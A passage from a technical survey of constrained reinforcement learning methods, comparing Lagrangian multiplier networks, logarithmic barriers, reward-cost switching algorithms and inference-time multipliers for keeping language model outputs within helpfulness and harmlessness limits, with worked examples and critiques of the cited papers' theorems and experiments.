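1. Improve the policy on the augmented Lagrangian, using the current multiplier for each state.
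2. Calculate the updated multiplier for a sample of states, and train the multiplier network to reproduce these values.
3. Increase ρ by 1% if the overall violation is more than 1/ρ, up to a maximum of 5.

Earlier methods moved the multiplier network's weights directly along the gradient of the violation, which can disturb the multipliers of neighbouring states. Fitting the network to explicit target values limits this side effect.

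The convergence theorem assumes that the return is concave and the cost convex in the policy, so it does not show that the quadratic term closes a duality gap. This assumption fails even for the agent that chooses how often to leave home. The theorem also assumes that the policy step finds an exact maximum and that the multiplier network fits its targets exactly. The paper cites classical theory for the claim that a finite ρ is enough.

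The experiments are one of the better controlled comparisons with other multiplier methods. Every Lagrangian method was built on the same algorithm, SAC, and run five times on each of eight simulated robot tasks. The ordinary scalar multiplier and the earlier multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID control and an augmented Lagrangian with a single multiplier oscillated less, but often earned less reward. The new method had the best overall combination of return and cost. Replacing its fitting step with direct gradient updates increased oscillation and worsened results, so the quadratic term alone doesn't account for the improvement.

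### Logarithmic barriers

A barrier method penalises a policy as its cost approaches the limit. The simplest version adds μ log(d − C(π)) to the return, a term that falls to minus infinity as the cost C(π) approaches the limit d. In the two-response example, p + μ log(0.2 − p) is highest at p = 0.2 − μ. Training starts with a large μ and shrinks it, so p rises towards 0.2 without exceeding it.

The barrier's gradient weights the cost by μ/(d − C(π)), which acts as a multiplier, so the method doesn't have to learn one. In the example, this weight is μ/μ = 1 at the maximum, which is the optimal multiplier. If a constraint is satisfied with plenty of slack, its weight goes to zero as μ shrinks.

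*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses logarithmic barriers to fine-tune language models. The logarithm is undefined once a model breaks the limit, so the method extends the barrier as a straight line when the margin to the limit falls below μ². With one constraint, this line has slope 1/μ, so for small μ the method penalizes violations much like a hinge with a large weight. In principle, a positive duality gap is therefore not an obstacle.

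The barrier method still requires a policy that satisfies the constraints with slack, and training must follow the optimum as μ shrinks. Exact minimisation at each μ would lead to the constrained optimum, but Dhillon and colleagues take only one gradient step at a time while reducing μ. They acknowledge that convergence is not guaranteed in this setting.

Noise in the cost estimate is a particular problem near the limit. With μ = 0.01, the two-response policy settles at a cost of 0.19, where the implied weight is 1. A noisy estimate of 0.195 doubles the weight, and an estimate of 0.2 raises it to 100. The paper uses a moving average of the cost, which reduces these jumps but responds late to changes in the policy.

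One method trains models to predict the responses in a set of instructional conversations while keeping average scores above chosen minimums. It combines two stages of fine-tuning and removes the KL penalty, so there is no need to keep a reference model in memory. One experiment limited the average response length of LLaMA-7B to ten different ranges, some only 12.5 tokens wide. Every average fell within its range, and the prediction loss was between 0.804 and 0.811, compared with 0.805 for ordinary fine-tuning. Individual responses could still fall well outside the range.

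They also compared barriers with learned multipliers on the same model and task objective, with minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Minimum helpfulness | Minimum harmlessness | Loss, learned multipliers | Loss, barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.822 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.822 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.825 | 0.820 |

Both methods met the minimums. The barrier method had a lower loss each time. The paper attributes this to better multipliers, since the models with learned multipliers overshot their targets. The differences are small, though, and the paper doesn't report how much the loss varies between training runs. Dhillon and colleagues found that learned multipliers are extremely sensitive to the learning rate, so a damped update might have narrowed the difference.

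### Switching between reward and cost

Primal methods have no multiplier or penalty weight. CRPO, a 2021 algorithm by Xu, Liang and Lan, checks every constraint in each round. If a cost exceeds its limit by more than a set tolerance, the next policy step reduces that cost. Otherwise, the step raises the reward.

The multiplier reappears in the ratio of cost steps to reward steps. Near the constrained optimum, the two kinds of step must cancel on average, so this ratio is close to λ⋆ if both use the same step size. In the two-response example, half the steps raise p and half lower it, so the ratio is 1.

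Ma and colleagues adapt CRPO to robust problems, where their example with home and away shows that the gap can be positive. They point out that CRPO can oscillate near the limit and doesn't remember the best feasible policy it has found. Their algorithm, rectified robust policy optimization, keeps a target for the worst-case return and chooses between three actions:

- If the policy violates a constraint by more than the tolerance δ, improve that constraint.
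- If its return is more than δ below the target, improve the return.
- Otherwise, store the policy and set the target to its return.

As printed, the last action leaves the policy unchanged. If measurements were exact, the next round would store the same policy again, and training would stall. Setting the target more than δ above the current return would force further improvement.

The theorem doesn't assume strong duality, but it does assume that estimates of worst-case returns are accurate and that every policy visits every state often enough. After T rounds, the expected loss of return and the constraint violation are both of order 1/√T, plus a term proportional to c, the largest difference between two possible versions of the dynamics. More training doesn't remove this term. An earlier version of the paper left it out, and a discussion during public review exposed the mistake. In the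 home example, the failure rate can range from 0.25 to 0.75, so c is 0.5 and the term may be large.

The guarantee has the important advantage of applying to one stored policy, not to an average over training. The algorithm measures each candidate before storing it, so primal recovery is not a separate problem. However, the guarantee depends on accurate measurements. If noise makes an unsafe policy look safe, the algorithm may store it, and choosing the highest return among many candidates makes such errors more likely.

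The theorem covers policies with a separate score for each state and action, and the experiments use a 24-square grid and the mountain-car control task. On the grid, CRPO learned a short route that is risky on a slippery floor, while the robust algorithm learned a longer, safer one. The comparison shows the value of planning for the worst case, but without a primal-dual baseline it doesn't test whether switching works better than using a multiplier.

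In the comparison on eight robot tasks, CRPO had trouble meeting the constraints even in simple navigation. But CRPO learned only from fresh data, while the Lagrangian methods built on SAC could reuse old data, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of switching.

### Constraining a frozen language model

A designer can also apply a multiplier when a language model generates its answers. This still relies on duality, but no new network has to represent the constrained policy. With a KL penalty, the formula for π_λ gives that policy in terms of the frozen model.

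*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* finds one multiplier for all prompts. Like the one-shot method of Huang and colleagues, it estimates each multiplier's effect from scored samples of the frozen model. The average cost of π_λ never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds the multiplier that meets the limit. The system then scores new responses by r − λc. In best-of-N sampling, it generates N responses to a prompt and returns the highest-scoring one.

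The paper describes this multiplier as exact for methods that score whole responses. It is exact for sampling from π_λ, but best-of-N is a different policy. In the two-response example with an even reference model and β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.139 and response B scores higher than A, so best-of-N returns A only if all N samples are A. This happens 25% of the time for N = 2, which exceeds the 20% limit, and 6% of the time for N = 4, which is stricter than necessary. Choosing among the candidates with probability proportional to exp((r − λc)/β) would approach π_λ as N grows.

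The finite-sample theorem's error bound is too loose to show how many responses calibration needs. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, a search range of 0 to 2 and β = 0.1, the bound is useful only with more than 10¹⁰⁰ responses per prompt. In practice, calibration worked much better than this bound suggests. On two models with 3 billion parameters, multipliers smaller than the calibrated one broke the limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

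The paper also used 1,024 prompts to compare decoding with fine-tuning. Best-of-N with the calibrated multiplier had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the decoding methods, but Safe RLHF did better, according to both the scoring models and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-N hardly changed with the multiplier. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated, so they may not have distinguished the two qualities well enough to show a trade-off.

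*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) calculates new multipliers for every token. Its method, SITAlign, takes ten possible next tokens, estimates the final scores each would lead to by sampling continuations, and favours tokens with a high weighted score. It replaces the dual function with a quadratic approximation around λ = 0, whose minimum can be calculated with a formula instead of an iterative search at each token.

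This approximation can fail badly when the KL penalty is weak. In the two-response example with β = 1, it gives a multiplier of about 2.7, close to the correct 2.4. With β = 0.1, it gives about 1,760 instead of 1.139, because the dual function is almost straight near zero and curves only at larger multipliers. With a multiplier of 1,760, the model would almost never give response A.

The theorems about SITAlign bound the error in the Lagrangian value, so they don't guarantee that the generated text meets its limits. In tests with GPT-4 as the judge, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of a method that maximises a weighted sum of the two scores. But the weighted-sum method was more harmless, and SITAlign only had to match the baseline's harmlessness half the time. The paper doesn't compare SITAlign with fine-tuning.

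A hinge also works at this stage, where it can apply to each response. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* scores ten candidates by reward minus a penalty on any cost above the limit. If at least one candidate is within the limit, a large enough weight on the penalty ensures that the chosen response exceeds the limit by little, if at all. Discarding all candidates over the limit would achieve this without a weight. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 when the candidates came from Safe RLHF. These guarantees depend on the cost model, and every answer requires generating several candidates.

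### The case for keeping multipliers

A multiplier shows a designer how much performance the policy gives up to meet a limit, as the value of 0.75 does in the problem with the sag. A hinge weight doesn't show this, because weights of 3 and 30 give the same policy. If each state has its own multiplier, the multipliers also show which states are dangerous. In the robot experiments, the learned multipliers around obstacles rose with the robot's speed, as its braking distance grew.

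Primal-dual training also adjusts the multipliers during a single run. Finding a fixed weight takes several runs, and Roy and colleagues found that the search grows quickly with the number of constraints. Primal-dual training adds one multiplier per constraint and can update all of them from the same batch of data.

A single large hinge weight for all constraints would avoid the search, but it must exceed the largest optimal multiplier. It is then far above the optimal multipliers of the other constraints, and with noisy batches, training keeps the policy further below their limits than necessary. Switching methods need no weights, but reducing one constrained quantity may raise another, and CRPO does not track which constraints have been hardest to meet, whereas a multiplier does so by growing with every violation.

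The experiments don't show that these advantages always outweigh the instability. The fixed hinge and the barrier each beat learned multipliers in their own papers' language-model tests, but neither test included PID control or an augmented Lagrangian. The robot comparison included both, and the best method in it still used multipliers but changed how training updates them.
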